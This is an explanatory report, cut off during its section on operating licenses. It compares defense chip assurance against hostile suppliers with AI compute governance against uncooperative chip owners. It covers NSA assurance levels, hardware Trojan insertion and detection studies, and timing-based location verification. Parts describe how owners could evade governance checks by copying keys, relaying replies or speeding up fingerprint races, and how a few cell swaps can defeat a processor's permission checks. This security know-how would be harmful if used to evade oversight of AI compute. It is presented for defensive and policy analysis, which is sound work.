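# Defense chip assurance and AI compute governance: opposite threat models

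## Who makes, owns and oversees an AI chip, and what a threat model is

Defense chip assurance means verifying that the microchips in military equipment do what their designers intended and nothing more. AI compute governance is a newer body of proposals for overseeing artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. A government or a treaty partner would use features of the chip to learn how its owner is using it, or to limit that use. The two fields share many techniques but differ in who the likely attacker is.

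Suppose a factory makes two copies of the same processor. One goes into a military radar. The armed force that owns the radar has never seen inside the factory, and it wants to know whether someone there altered the chip to fail or leak data at a critical moment. The other copy goes to a data center abroad, where it is used as an AI chip, one of thousands of processors that train and run large AI models. The government that permitted the sale is concerned about the buyer rather than the factory. It wants to know whether the company that bought the chip still has it and is using it as agreed.

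In this report, a supplier is anyone who designs, makes, packages, tests or delivers a chip before its owner receives it. The owner is whoever possesses the chip and controls the building that houses it. If one company holds the title and another runs the machines, the operator counts as the owner. The regulator is the government, international body or treaty partner that wants facts about the chip or limits on its use. One owner, the US Department of Defense, has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, when President Trump made that a secondary title by executive order, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Restores the United States Department of War* (2025). In July 2026 the House of Representatives voted 216 to 212 to pass a defense bill that would write the new name into law, as Freking reported in *House votes to adopt Department of War renaming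 in annual defense bill* (2026).

### From design to disposal

A design company, which for most AI chips is Nvidia, describes the circuit in a specialized language. It usually licenses standard parts, such as memory controllers and network interfaces, from other firms as ready-made blocks, sometimes in a form it cannot read. Software turns the description into a layout, and a mask maker turns the layout into plates that carry the pattern of each layer. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, uses the plates to print the layers onto silicon wafers. For the most advanced AI chips, the foundry is usually TSMC in Taiwan. A packaging firm then cuts up the wafers and mounts each piece of silicon in its housing, and a test firm runs known inputs through the packaged chips and discards those that fail.

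All these firms hold the chip, or the files that define it, before the owner does. This division of labor developed during the 1990s and after. *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005), by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, described companies that had once done everything from product definition to final test and were now contracting out nearly all of it. The Pentagon's accreditation scheme for chip companies divides the work in the same way. The Defense Microelectronics Activity's *Trusted Supplier Program* page lists design, masks, foundry work, packaging and test as separate services, and also lists brokers.

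Brokers are on the list because a finished chip may change hands several times on its way to a user. The Defense Department does not buy most of its chips itself. The Defense Science Board found that subsystem designers usually choose them, and that even a weapon's main contractor knows little about where they came from. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recounts a reported case in which 2,400 commercial AI chips reached China through Malaysia. A smuggler bought them through a Malaysian front company and put them in a data center there, where inspectors could see them, before sending them on, so even an accurate inspection did not show where they would end up.

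Once installed, the chip stays with its owner for years. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses a lifetime of about three years for an AI chip, while weapons can stay in service long after their chips have gone out of production. When the owner is finished with the chip, it passes to a recycler or a second-hand buyer, usually still working and still containing any secrets its maker stored in it. Old parts are also resold as new. *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (Blessing, 2025) dates a Defense Department policy against counterfeit parts to 2013.

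Delivery is the important moment for security because it changes who has physical access to the chip. Before delivery, suppliers have access but the future owner does not. Afterward, the owner can do anything to the chip that their equipment allows, while the designer keeps at most a remote connection through software updates. A regulator may never have physical access.

### The parts of a threat model

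A threat model is a statement of what a security measure has to withstand. It names the protected party, whose interests the measure serves, and the asset, which is what that party stands to lose. It names the adversary, the access the adversary has to the chip, and the resources in money, skill and time that the adversary can spend. Without these the word "secure" has no definite meaning, since a chip that defeats a thief with a laptop may be helpless against a well-equipped laboratory. For the two copies of the processor the parts come out like this:

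| Part | Chip in a radar | AI chip in a foreign data center |
|---|---|---|
| Protected party | The owner | The regulator |
| Asset | A radar that works; the secrets in the chip's design | True facts about the chip's place and use; the power to limit that use |
| Adversary | A supplier, or a hostile state's agent inside one | The owner |
| Access | Design files, masks, wafers and packages before delivery; little afterwards | The finished chip, its power supply and its network, for years; no access to the factory |
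| Resources | Up to those of a state, but the change must be in place before delivery | From one firm's budget to a state's, with many identical chips to practice on |

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) uses "adversary" as a technical term for anyone who tries to get around a mechanism on a chip, including an ordinary company that wants to evade a rule. O'Gara and colleagues observe that a major purpose of chip security has been to protect users' secrets, but that monitoring AI chips calls for a threat model in which the users may be the attackers. This contrast makes it easy to claim that one threat model simply inverts the other.

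The row on resources leaves out a lot of detail. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts adversaries into commercial firms, non-state groups and nation-states, which is roughly a ranking by budget. Adversaries also differ in how much they mind detection, and CNAS distinguishes three settings on that basis. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very anxious to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they spend substantial sums but still want to avoid discovery. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend heavily and do not care who knows.

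*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes small security circuits, spread across a chip, that keep it from working without permission. In its threat model, the main goal is to stop unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips, and the main adversary is a secret project outside any government, with hardware expertise and around $1 billion. A more ambitious version assumes a state that has the chips in hand and attacks them openly. The number of chips matters as much as the budget, because an attack that takes a skilled team a month per chip defeats a design meant to protect every single chip but does little to unlock a cluster of 10,000.

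Another goal in the same threat model is to prevent anyone from using the security circuits to block legitimate work or steal data from the chip. This goal protects the owner, so a single chip can need more than one threat model, with the parties in different roles.

### Secret keys, signatures and attestation

A regulator who cannot enter the data center has to rely on messages from the chip, and those messages pass through equipment the owner controls. Cryptography lets the regulator tell a real message from one the owner made up.

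A digital signature relies on a pair of very large numbers: a secret key that stays inside the chip and a public key that anyone can have. The keys are mathematically related, but nobody knows a practical way to work out the secret key from the public one. To sign a message, the chip combines it with the secret key to produce a short string, the signature. Anyone who has the public key can check that the signature fits that exact message. The check fails if even one character of the message changes, and there is no feasible way to produce a signature that passes without the secret key.

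Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity or its state. In a typical exchange, a distant server sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip combines that number with a digital fingerprint of its firmware (the low-level software that controls it), signs the result, and sends it back. The server checks the signature against the public key on file for that chip and compares the fingerprint with the approved one. The random number is there to stop the owner from recording a valid response and replaying it later. According to CNAS, Google already uses mechanisms on its chips to check remotely that nobody has compromised the machines in its data centers, though in that case the owner is checking its own chips for its own benefit.

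Location verification estimates where a chip is from the timing of its signed replies, and it fails if the owner can read the chip's secret key. O'Gara and colleagues describe how the owner could load the key onto a second chip in a permitted country, let that chip answer, and move the first one anywhere. A serial number is even weaker because it can be copied without extracting a secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rejects plain serial numbers for adversarial use and suggests a secret key or a physical unclonable function, a circuit that derives its identity from tiny manufacturing variations that no factory can deliberately reproduce.

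Even if the key is secure, a signature proves only where a statement came from. If the owner has tampered with the circuit that counts a chip's operations, the chip will put a valid signature on a false count. A regulator who distrusts the owner must also still trust the factory if it loads the key, because a dishonest employee could keep a copy.

A chip can also check signatures. In secure boot, it stores the manufacturer's public key and runs only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Operating licenses, without which a chip would stop or slow down, would be checked the same way. The stored key must be unchangeable, though it need not be secret, because an owner who could replace it with his own public key could sign anything he wanted the chip to accept.

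### Resistant, evident, responsive

Keys and meters are physical things on the owner's premises. O'Gara and colleagues point out that the tools for attacking them are getting cheaper, including electron microscopes that image a chip's circuits and focused ion beams that add or remove material on a finished chip. Measures against this sort of interference are called anti-tamper, and they work in quite different ways.

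A tamper-resistant measure, such as setting a chip in a material that is difficult to cut or dissolve, makes an attack too expensive for some attackers, but not all. A tamper-evident measure leaves marks that an inspector can find quickly and cheaply, like a broken seal on a medicine bottle, but does not stop the attack. A tamper-responsive measure (O'Gara and colleagues write "tamper-respondent") reacts to an attack in a way that defeats it. For example, a fine mesh of wires can surround the chip, and the device erases its keys when someone breaks through the mesh. Some commercial security modules already do this. More drastic ideas include a thin reactive layer that burns the silicon.

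A tamper response usually needs electricity, so an attacker may begin by cutting the power. One remedy is a battery, and another is an enclosure that works as a physical unclonable function, which generates the key from irregularities in the casing. Drilling into the casing changes those irregularities, so the key can no longer be generated, whether or not the power is on.

O'Gara and colleagues reserve "tamper-proof" for measures that no relevant attacker has the skill or money to defeat, so nobody can call a chip tamper-proof before writing down a threat model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses the word for a chip that destroys its own capabilities when someone opens it. A device could easily meet this second definition without meeting the first.

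Tamper evidence is the easiest of these to believe in, but it requires an inspection by someone acting for the protected party. The owner of a radar can open it himself, whereas a regulator needs a right of entry to inspect someone else's chips. CNAS therefore thinks tamper-evident chips could be enough where occasional physical inspections are possible. Ansari goes further, arguing that tamper evidence is the right standard for AI chips generally, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which verifies nuclear agreements. This argument is persuasive when the chip's owner fears discovery. Tamper evidence does much less against an openly adversarial owner, who may have finished a forbidden training run by the time an inspector finds the broken seal.

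### Where the two fields came from

The American program for trusted chips began with an October 2003 call by Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz for a strategy to secure the supply. In 2004, as Blessing recounts, the Defense Department and the National Security Agency (NSA) set up the Trusted Foundry Program, and the department later signed a ten-year contract with IBM as its sole provider of secure manufacturing. In January 2004, the NSA's Trusted Access Program Office published a definition that based trust on an assessment of the people and processes behind a chip. The Defense Science Board gave the reason a year later: "Trust cannot be added to integrated circuits after fabrication", because neither electrical testing nor reverse engineering could reliably find a malicious change. By 2007 the program had spread from foundries to design, packaging and test firms, today's trusted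 suppliers. IBM's factories went to GlobalFoundries in 2015, and in 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped pursuing the most advanced chips, which left the department's contracts without a source for them. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) found that most of the advanced commercial chips the department needed for AI came from foreign-owned plants abroad, which its own policies barred it from using. In 2025 the department issued an instruction that calls for evidence about the chip, chiefly when no trusted supplier is available. This is hardware assurance in the strict sense, confidence that rests on evidence, and the guidance grades it by level.

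AI compute governance has a shorter history, and much of it starts from export controls. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. A year later the Commerce Department asked for proposals for technical features that could limit the training of large AI models, and suggested that chips with such features might be exempt from the controls. CNAS responded in January 2024 with a design for "on-chip governance mechanisms", built around a security module that would block a chip without valid firmware or, where the rules required one, a current license. Later authors mostly write "hardware-enabled mechanism", but this report uses "governance mechanism" for any chip feature that reports on the chip to a regulator or limits its use on a regulator's behalf. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposed adding a second processor inside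 a tamper-proof enclosure, with rules set by the chip's owner alone or by a quorum of states.

The case for governing chips rather than data or algorithms is that chips are physical objects, which nobody can copy over the internet. Ansari gives the usual argument that computing power is detectable, because large training runs draw a great deal of electricity; excludable, because a government can block a sale; and quantifiable, because the number of operations can serve as a rough measure of what a model can do. Few companies make AI chips, and O'Gara and colleagues add that high-end data-center AI chips were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules for them need not affect phones or cars.

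Each of these points is weaker in practice. Chips are countable, but CNAS found in 2024 that neither exporters nor officials could reliably tell who held them after export. Ansari similarly complains that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on developers' own figures for training compute, with no independent technical check. The number of makers may not stay small, now that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design their own AI chips. Ansari estimates that the most demanding mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy. That is about as long as he expects chipmaking to stay concentrated enough for anyone to require them.

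## The hostile supplier: what defense chip assurance protects against

NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) defines hardware assurance as evidence-based confidence that an adversary has not given a custom chip or its configuration unexpected characteristics or unintended behavior. The definition also covers known weaknesses that would let an adversary influence the system later. The harm ranges from a part that wears out early to a complex change in what the chip does. Custom chips include application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which a factory makes for one purpose, and field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture.

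"Unexpected" and "unintended" here mean unexpected and unintended by the owner. A remote shutdown circuit that an air force orders for its missiles is a feature, but if a supplier secretly adds the same circuit for a foreign government, the chip doesn't meet the definition, even if nobody ever sends the signal. The definition doesn't cover honest design mistakes that no adversary could exploit, which are a matter for ordinary quality control.

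### Three levels and five criteria

The NSA guidance sorts systems into three levels of assurance by how badly their failure would harm the United States. At the first level, a failure would meaningfully reduce a government capability, but the armed forces could still do everything essential. At the second, the consequences would be grave and essential capabilities might suffer, but backups could take over and the failure would not spread across many other systems. At the third, a failure would interrupt essential capabilities, could spread across many other systems at once, and might threaten the government's survival. The guidance does not cover systems whose failure would do less harm than the first level describes.

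The level then determines which attacks a chip must withstand. NSA judges an attack by the access, technology and investment it requires and by its usefulness to the adversary. Usefulness depends on the value of the effect and on targetability, which is how well the adversary can direct the effect at a chosen system at a chosen time. Each level in the table also includes the attacks in the columns to its left.

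| Criterion | First level | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | One available entry point, such as a network with an internet connection or one American without a security clearance | One difficult entry point, such as an isolated network or one American with a clearance; or several available ones | Several difficult entry points |
| Technology | Public tools, or simple advances on them | Techniques that research has shown to work but nobody sells | Techniques that a known adversary could feasibly develop |
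| Investment | Up to about 6 person-years of expert work | Up to 50 work-years from a large team with mixed skills | A program under the direction of a nation-state |
| Value of effect | Disables or subverts the system | Plants a weakness for later use | Degrades performance in a general way |
| Targetability | The adversary can aim and time the effect | Only some systems are vulnerable, and the adversary cannot choose which | Blind: the adversary can hardly predict or control the outcome |

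From left to right, the attacks become more expensive in the first three rows and less useful in the last two. A hostile state would try cheap, effective attacks first, so every system has to stop those. Only the most important systems need protection against attacks that are very expensive or may not achieve much. Even for these systems, NSA recommends a separate analysis of each one, which can rule out attacks that are extremely expensive, blind and also of little value.

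An attack counts as a first-level threat only if it meets all five first-level criteria. One example is an engineer without a clearance who spends a few months using ordinary design software to add a circuit that silences a radio when it receives a coded signal. Every system in the scheme must guard against this kind of attack. If the engineer could only make the radios wear out a few years early, the attack would move to a higher level because the adversary could not time the failure. It would also move up if it needed help from a colleague with a clearance.

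NSA assumes that the adversary is a nation-state at every level, so its levels measure how much effort an attack would take a state, whereas Ansari's scheme sorts adversaries by type. Even at the first level, NSA counts any network with an internet connection as an available entry point, regardless of its protections, along with any foreign-owned company that services any part of the supply chain. A chip from TSMC therefore has an available entry point under this rule, however secure TSMC is.

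### From an airplane to its components

NSA uses the example of an airplane to show how a program office, the team responsible for developing a weapon, sets levels for individual chips. The official with final authority over the program first decides that the airplane as a whole needs the third level. The office then lists the critical components, provisionally assigns them all the third level, and works out how each one's failure would affect the mission. Components stay at the third level if their failure would end the mission or degrade it unacceptably. They drop to the second level if the degradation would be partial and acceptable, and to the first if it would be negligible. Finally, the office applies the protections for each component's level.

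Connections between components can undo these reductions. Suppose a chip only reports the cabin temperature. Its failure would barely affect the mission, so it would drop to the first level. But if it shares an unfiltered data connection with the flight computer, it has to return to the third, because NSA does not allow a component to have a lower level than one it shares such a connection with. An adversary could take over the temperature chip and use it to reach the flight computer. NSA gives the similar example of a simple power distribution component that holds no secrets but whose subversion could be catastrophic. Designers who want to use cheaper, less protected parts therefore have to isolate them.

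### The 2026 guidance on custom chips

In 2022 NSA announced separate guides for FPGAs, fully custom chips and off-the-shelf chips, at all three levels. According to the publication list in NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*, FPGA guides for each level were out by June 2023. The first documents on ASICs, a catalog of threats and a guide to best practices at the first level, followed on August 25, 2026.

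The catalog sorts the ways an adversary could compromise an ASIC into 18 categories, as IC News reported in *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. The categories include tampering with the design requirements, the designers' computer systems, the design software and circuit blocks bought from other firms. Two more guides are due, one for each of the higher levels. *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats* (Jamison, 2026) describes rating threats by the same five factors as in 2022.

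Rambus, a chip company that also sells security technology, has published a fuller account of the first-level guide. According to Rambus, the guide covers every stage from the first requirements to wafer manufacturing, test, packaging and delivery, as well as the user documentation. Programs must still use accredited suppliers unless they request a waiver, and they should carry out additional checks on any work done outside accredited firms. Each program studies its own threats and chooses among the several protections in the guide.

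NSA's first-level guide mainly covers packages with a single piece of silicon. It excludes multi-chip modules and three-dimensional packaging, although some of its advice may still apply to them. Data-center AI chips usually fall outside its main scope because they combine one or more processors with stacks of memory in one package. The guide also excludes firmware and other software. NSA treats confidentiality mostly as a separate security question, except where it overlaps with assurance. A chip could therefore satisfy the guide and still run compromised firmware, or contain a design that a competitor has already stolen.

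### Accrediting the supplier or examining the chip's record

The older way to gain confidence in a chip is to accredit the companies that make it. Department of Defense Instruction 5200.44, as quoted by the nonprofit Aerospace Corporation, requires the department to buy chips custom-made for military use from suppliers accredited by the Defense Microelectronics Activity. The Trusted Foundry program applies this approach by adding security procedures to a commercial production line at GlobalFoundries.

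Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance (MQA) is a newer approach that examines data from the chip's design and manufacture. Chip factories record detailed measurements at each step to catch defects, and independent reviewers could search the same records for signs of tampering. If a batch of wafers waits unexpectedly between two steps, someone may have had a chance to interfere with it. If one batch went through different process settings from the rest, the reviewers would want to know why. Records of how many chips the factory made can also show whether it produced extra copies for someone else.

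Congress was interested in MQA because it would let the department use commercial factories without requiring classified buildings or cleared staff. The department had told its inspector general that it could not plan a transition until somebody had proved MQA at least as protective as Trusted Foundry. A congressional committee worried that no security model could pass such a test, and asked the Air Force's chief scientist, Victoria Coleman, for an independent review. *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023) presented the consensus of 27 experts from government, the defense and chip industries, and universities.

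The department was using Trusted Foundry as its benchmark, but the panel found that the program's main purpose is to keep classified information from unauthorized people. The program assumes, without verifying, that good commercial practice protects the chip's integrity. Coleman says it is reasonable to assume, but impossible to prove, that cleared staff have not subverted production. She summarizes Trusted Foundry as relying on trust in people, and MQA as relying on trust in data.

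The review panel called MQA's name a misnomer, because people can evaluate assurance from evidence but cannot measure it as a quantity. The main trial was the Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes program, in which BAE and Raytheon teams designed a microprocessor for spacecraft, a chip with both analog and digital circuits, and a digital transceiver. Intel made two of the chips and GlobalFoundries made the third. The companies supplied nearly all the data the draft standard required, since they already collected it, and the reviewers found inconsistencies and previously undetected vulnerabilities. However, the data formats varied, the volume was daunting, and licenses restricted sharing of some software and circuit vendors' data. The trial covered only first-level threats and did not include packaging, and the evaluation of the manufacturing data was unfinished at the time of the review.

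A program for military GPS receivers shows why the department wanted an alternative. The program needed a manufacturing process that no accredited supplier offered, and officials refused to waive the rule. It developed its own protections, which overlapped by more than 80% with the draft first-level MQA guidance, and eventually won approval to use a commercial foundry as a pilot, though getting access took more than two years. The designers also hid the chip's military features until it was configured after manufacture, so the factory never had to see them. At the time of the review, the most advanced accredited process was GlobalFoundries' 12-nanometer process, and there was no plan to extend accreditation to more advanced technology.

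Most surprisingly, the panel rated the likelihood of malicious alteration low during mask and wafer manufacturing, and high during design, packaging, testing and configuration. It thought an adversary would find it extremely difficult to alter a modern wafer process without detection, and it criticized earlier programs for concentrating on the factory. These ratings are expert judgments, some from people in the industry under review, and the briefing contains no attack data to support them. They still give serious reason to question a policy that for years treated chips as trusted if they came from a trusted foundry.

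Coleman proposed using both approaches, with Trusted Foundry or similar controls to protect secrets and MQA to protect integrity. Current policy also combines them. The Department of Defense's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025) lets programs turn to evidence when no trusted supplier is available. It defines evidence-based assurance as justified confidence from a logical evaluation of evidence, and counts the use of an accredited supplier as part of that evidence, along with test results and security features. Off-the-shelf chips remain the weak point. They make up the vast majority of the chips in military systems, according to Coleman, yet the department had not included them in its MQA work, and NSA's publication list still has no guide for them.

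### Hardware Trojans

The deliberate alteration of most concern to assurance programs is a hardware Trojan, a malicious change made to a chip during design or manufacture. It often has a trigger, which detects a particular condition, and a payload, which does the damage. The payload might disable the chip, leak a secret key or let an ordinary program control the whole machine.

Ordinary testing is very unlikely to find a Trojan with a well-chosen trigger. Suppose the chip works correctly until one particular 64-bit number appears on an internal connection. There are 2^64 possible numbers, or about 18 billion billion, so a tester who tried a billion every second would need about 585 years to try them all. Real triggers can also depend on a sequence of events.

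Inspectors can instead open the chip and compare what they see with the design. In 2005, the Defense Science Board did not believe this could reliably find malicious changes. The best public test is a 2023 experiment by Puschner and colleagues on four chips made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometers (smaller numbers mean a newer process with finer features). They photographed the back of each chip's circuitry with a scanning electron microscope and compared the images with the design files. The comparison covered standard cells, the small ready-made circuits from which designers build most digital logic. A red team had introduced mismatches by substituting cells, and a blue team had to find them without knowing what or where they were.

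The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, according to All About Circuits. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports that the team found every change in the three older chips, so all three misses were in the 28-nanometer chip. At 28 nanometers, a speck of dust or a hair could hide a whole row of cells. The software also raised 500 false alarms. The team examined more than 1.5 million cells, according to *Researchers Spot Silicon-Level Hardware Trojans in Chips*, so that is about one false alarm for every 3,000 cells. But only about 7% of the flagged cells were real changes, and a person would have to check the rest.

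It was unclear whether the newest chip was harder because of poor images or because its cells really looked alike. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, went back to the same images to find out. They described each type of cell by the positions of its vias, the tiny vertical connections that show up as bright dots. To reduce noise, they aligned 50 examples of each type and kept the dots that appeared in most of them. Their similarity score for two types is

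similarity = matched vias / (matched vias + unmatched vias).

For example, 12 matched and 4 unmatched vias give a score of 12/16, or 0.75. A score of 1 means the method cannot distinguish the two types at all.

They compared only cells of the same width with different functions, because swapping cells with the same function would achieve nothing. The average similarity was between 0.35 and about 0.37 for the three older processes and 0.5 at 28 nanometers. Five pairs at 28 nanometers scored 1, compared with one pair each at 90 and 40 nanometers and none at 65. The near-identical pairs were often logical opposites, such as a buffer, which passes on its input unchanged, and an inverter, which reverses it.

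On the 2023 challenge, the new method missed none of the changes at any of the four nodes, and it reduced the false alarms on three of the chips. But the red team had mostly swapped cells without looking for the closest match, and a real attacker would choose pairs that look alike. When Dorschel and colleagues tested the five identical-looking pairs at 28 nanometers, their method missed a very high share of the swaps. The 92.5% detection rate from 2023 is therefore a poor estimate of the chance of catching a skilled saboteur.

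Dorschel and colleagues altered the layout of Ibex, a small processor core, to show how little a saboteur would need to change. Two swaps between inverters and buffers at 28 nanometers, or three similar swaps at 65, made the circuit that checks a program's permissions approve every request. Any program could then do what only the operating system should be able to do. The connections in the altered cells matched those in the originals, so no wires had to move. The researchers did not manufacture these processors but relied on existing images of the same cells. Their Trojan had no trigger, so it would become evident as soon as a program tried to do something forbidden. A version with a trigger would need considerably more changes.

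This result is in some tension with the confidence Coleman's panel had in the factory. Dorschel and colleagues argue that one person with access to the design files, inside the foundry or on the way to it, could make such a swap, and normal production would then build the altered design. They did not test the attack against a real foundry's internal checks, which the panel considered very strong. The two groups could both be right if the weakest point is the handover of the files, before wafer production starts, but no public experiment has settled the question.

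### What inspection cannot establish

Image comparison can only show whether a chip matches its design. If the saboteur worked at the design company, or sold it a circuit block containing a Trojan, the chip will match the sabotaged design. Dorschel and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the finished design is clean, whereas Coleman's panel rated design among the riskiest stages. The 2023 comparison also covered only the chip's standard-cell area. Some attacks change the chemical treatment of the silicon without altering the visible pattern, and finding those would take more specialized and expensive imaging.

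High-resolution inspection usually destroys the chip, so inspectors have to judge the chips they keep by the ones they destroy. This works well for a change to the mask, which appears in every chip made from it, but less well for an attack on part of a shipment. If a fraction *f* of the chips is bad and inspectors destroy *n* at random, the chance that they miss all the bad ones is roughly (1 − *f*)^*n*. With one bad chip in a hundred and 50 destroyed samples, that chance is about 60%, even if the inspectors recognize every bad chip they open.

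Results from 28 nanometers may not carry over to leading AI chips, whose makers use much finer processes. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest on a 7-nanometer process that tested prevention at the layout stage. Four teams with 23 chip designers in total tried to leave no opening for Trojans in their layouts, while three specialists tried to insert them. Even the highly optimized layouts had some weaknesses that the attackers could exploit.

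Dorschel and colleagues do offer one defense. Since their method identifies the lookalike cells in advance, designers of sensitive chips can tell their software not to use them, with little increase in area or loss of speed. The owner of a military chip can require this in the contract before the design begins, but the buyer of an off-the-shelf chip can't, because somebody else chose the cells long before the sale.

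## The uncooperative owner: what AI compute governance protects against

An AI chip can be free of sabotage and work as designed, yet still be a problem for a regulator if it is in a country where selling it is illegal, or if its owner uses it for a training run they promised not to start. The owner knows where the chip is and how it is being used, and may have good reason to hide this. Location verification, operating licenses and usage metering are proposals for using the chip itself to reveal these facts or provide some control over them. Each proposal depends on the owner being unable to do certain things, which differ from one proposal to the next.

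### Location verification

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compares GPS with other ways to locate a chip. It advises against relying on GPS alone, because the signals may not reach the inside of a data center and are easy to forge. One group of researchers forged them for about $200. The paper recommends a method based on timing instead.

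The regulator, or a manufacturer acting for it, sets up servers, called landmarks, at known locations. Each landmark sends the chip a random number to sign, as in the attestation exchange described earlier, and times the reply. The regulator then checks whether the times are consistent with the location the owner claims for the chip.

A signal takes time to travel, so a quick reply can only come from nearby:

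maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2.

Suppose the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, or 5 milliseconds each way. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber, so if the signal traveled through fiber, the chip is within about 1,000 km of the landmark. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, which raises the limit to 1,500 km.

The larger figure is the safe one because a radio or satellite link can carry a signal faster than fiber, but no signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum. The regulator can safely ignore the time the chip takes to compute its signature, since treating all 10 milliseconds as travel time only makes the circle larger than necessary.

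The owner can always delay a chip's reply. If a chip beside a landmark waited a second before replying, the timing would be consistent with anywhere on Earth. But a slow reply can't prove that the chip is in a permitted country. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume a chip is in a forbidden location if the measurements can't rule that out.

This rule would be hard on honest owners, because internet traffic rarely takes the direct route. IAPS gives the example of a message that traveled 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, which are about 7,500 km apart. Even without any other delay, the round trip would take about 110 milliseconds. That would put the safe limit at over 16,500 km, which rules out almost nowhere on Earth. After some experiments with real response times, IAPS expected the vacuum limit to fail honest chips quite often, perhaps in more than half of cases.

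Landmarks therefore have to be close to the chips, and how close depends on how far away the border is. Seoul is about 600 km from Qingdao in China, so a landmark in Seoul needs a reply within 4 milliseconds to rule out Qingdao. Gdansk in Poland is only about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, so a landmark there would need a reply within about 0.7 milliseconds, including the time for the signature.

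Combining the circles from several landmarks narrows the area. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested this on a rented cloud machine, using the vacuum limit. The measurements were consistent with the machine's true site and ruled out all but two of 11 decoy data-center sites around the world. One of the 169 landmarks that responded recorded an impossibly fast reply because its registered location was wrong. The method discarded that result as inconsistent with the rest, but a regulator still needs accurate locations for its landmarks.

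To avoid failing honest chips, a regulator can accept slightly slower replies. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal to check chips over mobile networks, calculates that each extra millisecond lets the owner hide about 100 km of fiber. In its simulations, a low-latency 5G service cut the variation in reply times to 2.6 milliseconds, and the check rejected every reply relayed over 300 km. That variation corresponds to 260 km of fiber, so shorter moves would probably be harder to catch.

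Timing also fails if the owner can interfere with the landmarks or their clocks. Regulators can guard against this by using many well-protected landmarks, and O'Gara and colleagues mention one published method that still works when some of them are compromised. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, point out that a chip also can't answer while it is in a crate or a warehouse, so a smuggler who diverts it on the way to its first data center goes unnoticed until the chip fails to appear.

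The check need not tell the regulator much about an honest owner. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a variant in which the chip's security processor contacts the landmark and measures the delay itself, possibly without identifying itself. The processor can then sign a statement that it is in an allowed area without revealing even its approximate position. The regulator would have to trust the processor's measurement as well as its key.

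### The secret key and the limits of confidential computing

Even perfect timing measurements locate only the device that holds the secret key, so the owner must be unable to read the key no matter how long he has the chip.

Nvidia's recent AI chips already contain suitable keys as part of their confidential computing features. These isolate a program and its data from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, so a company can rent a computer without letting the cloud provider read its work. Ansari explains that the factory fuses the keys that support secure boot and attestation into Nvidia's H100. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that Nvidia's location feature relies on these confidential computing functions and on delays in communicating with servers that Nvidia runs.

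Confidential computing already treats the machine's operator as a possible adversary, but mainly one who attacks through software. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) cites an August 2025 Nvidia white paper for the fact that Nvidia's version is not designed to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access. Ansari, drawing on the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, describes sophisticated physical attacks as generally out of scope for such systems. Research from 2025 and 2026 broadly treats existing protections as insufficient on their own against a capable owner with physical access to the chip.

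The features can still help with governance, because many owners have neither the skill nor the desire to attack their own chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* notes that a location check only requires a chip to prove its identity reliably. A designer could therefore make the check much more trustworthy by protecting the chip's key better, without building a processor that supervises everything the chip does.

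Tee and Happel propose a method that doesn't need the key. It identifies a chip by small manufacturing differences, like the physical unclonable functions described earlier, but uses only software. Parts of the chip race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed varies between chips. Before the sale, the regulator runs this race with many random starting values, called seeds, and stores the results. Later, a landmark sends a seed it hasn't used before, to prevent replays, and compares the chip's answer with the stored one.

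Tee and Happel tested this on 24 rented Nvidia H200 chips. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100%. These are good results for a small test, but each run took about 2.9 seconds, much longer than the delays a location check measures. An owner who could finish the race 1% sooner would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide 2,900 km of fiber. Tee and Happel acknowledge that their method fails if an owner can speed up or simulate the race. They also haven't shown that the fingerprints stay stable as chips age, change temperature or move.

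### Operating licenses

The regulator learns from location verification that something is wrong, but the chip keeps working. An operating license can stop the chip. O'Gara and colleagues divide the mechanism into a license, which is a signed digital message that permits a certain amount of work; a meter, which counts the work; and a throttle, which slows or stops the chip when the permission runs out.

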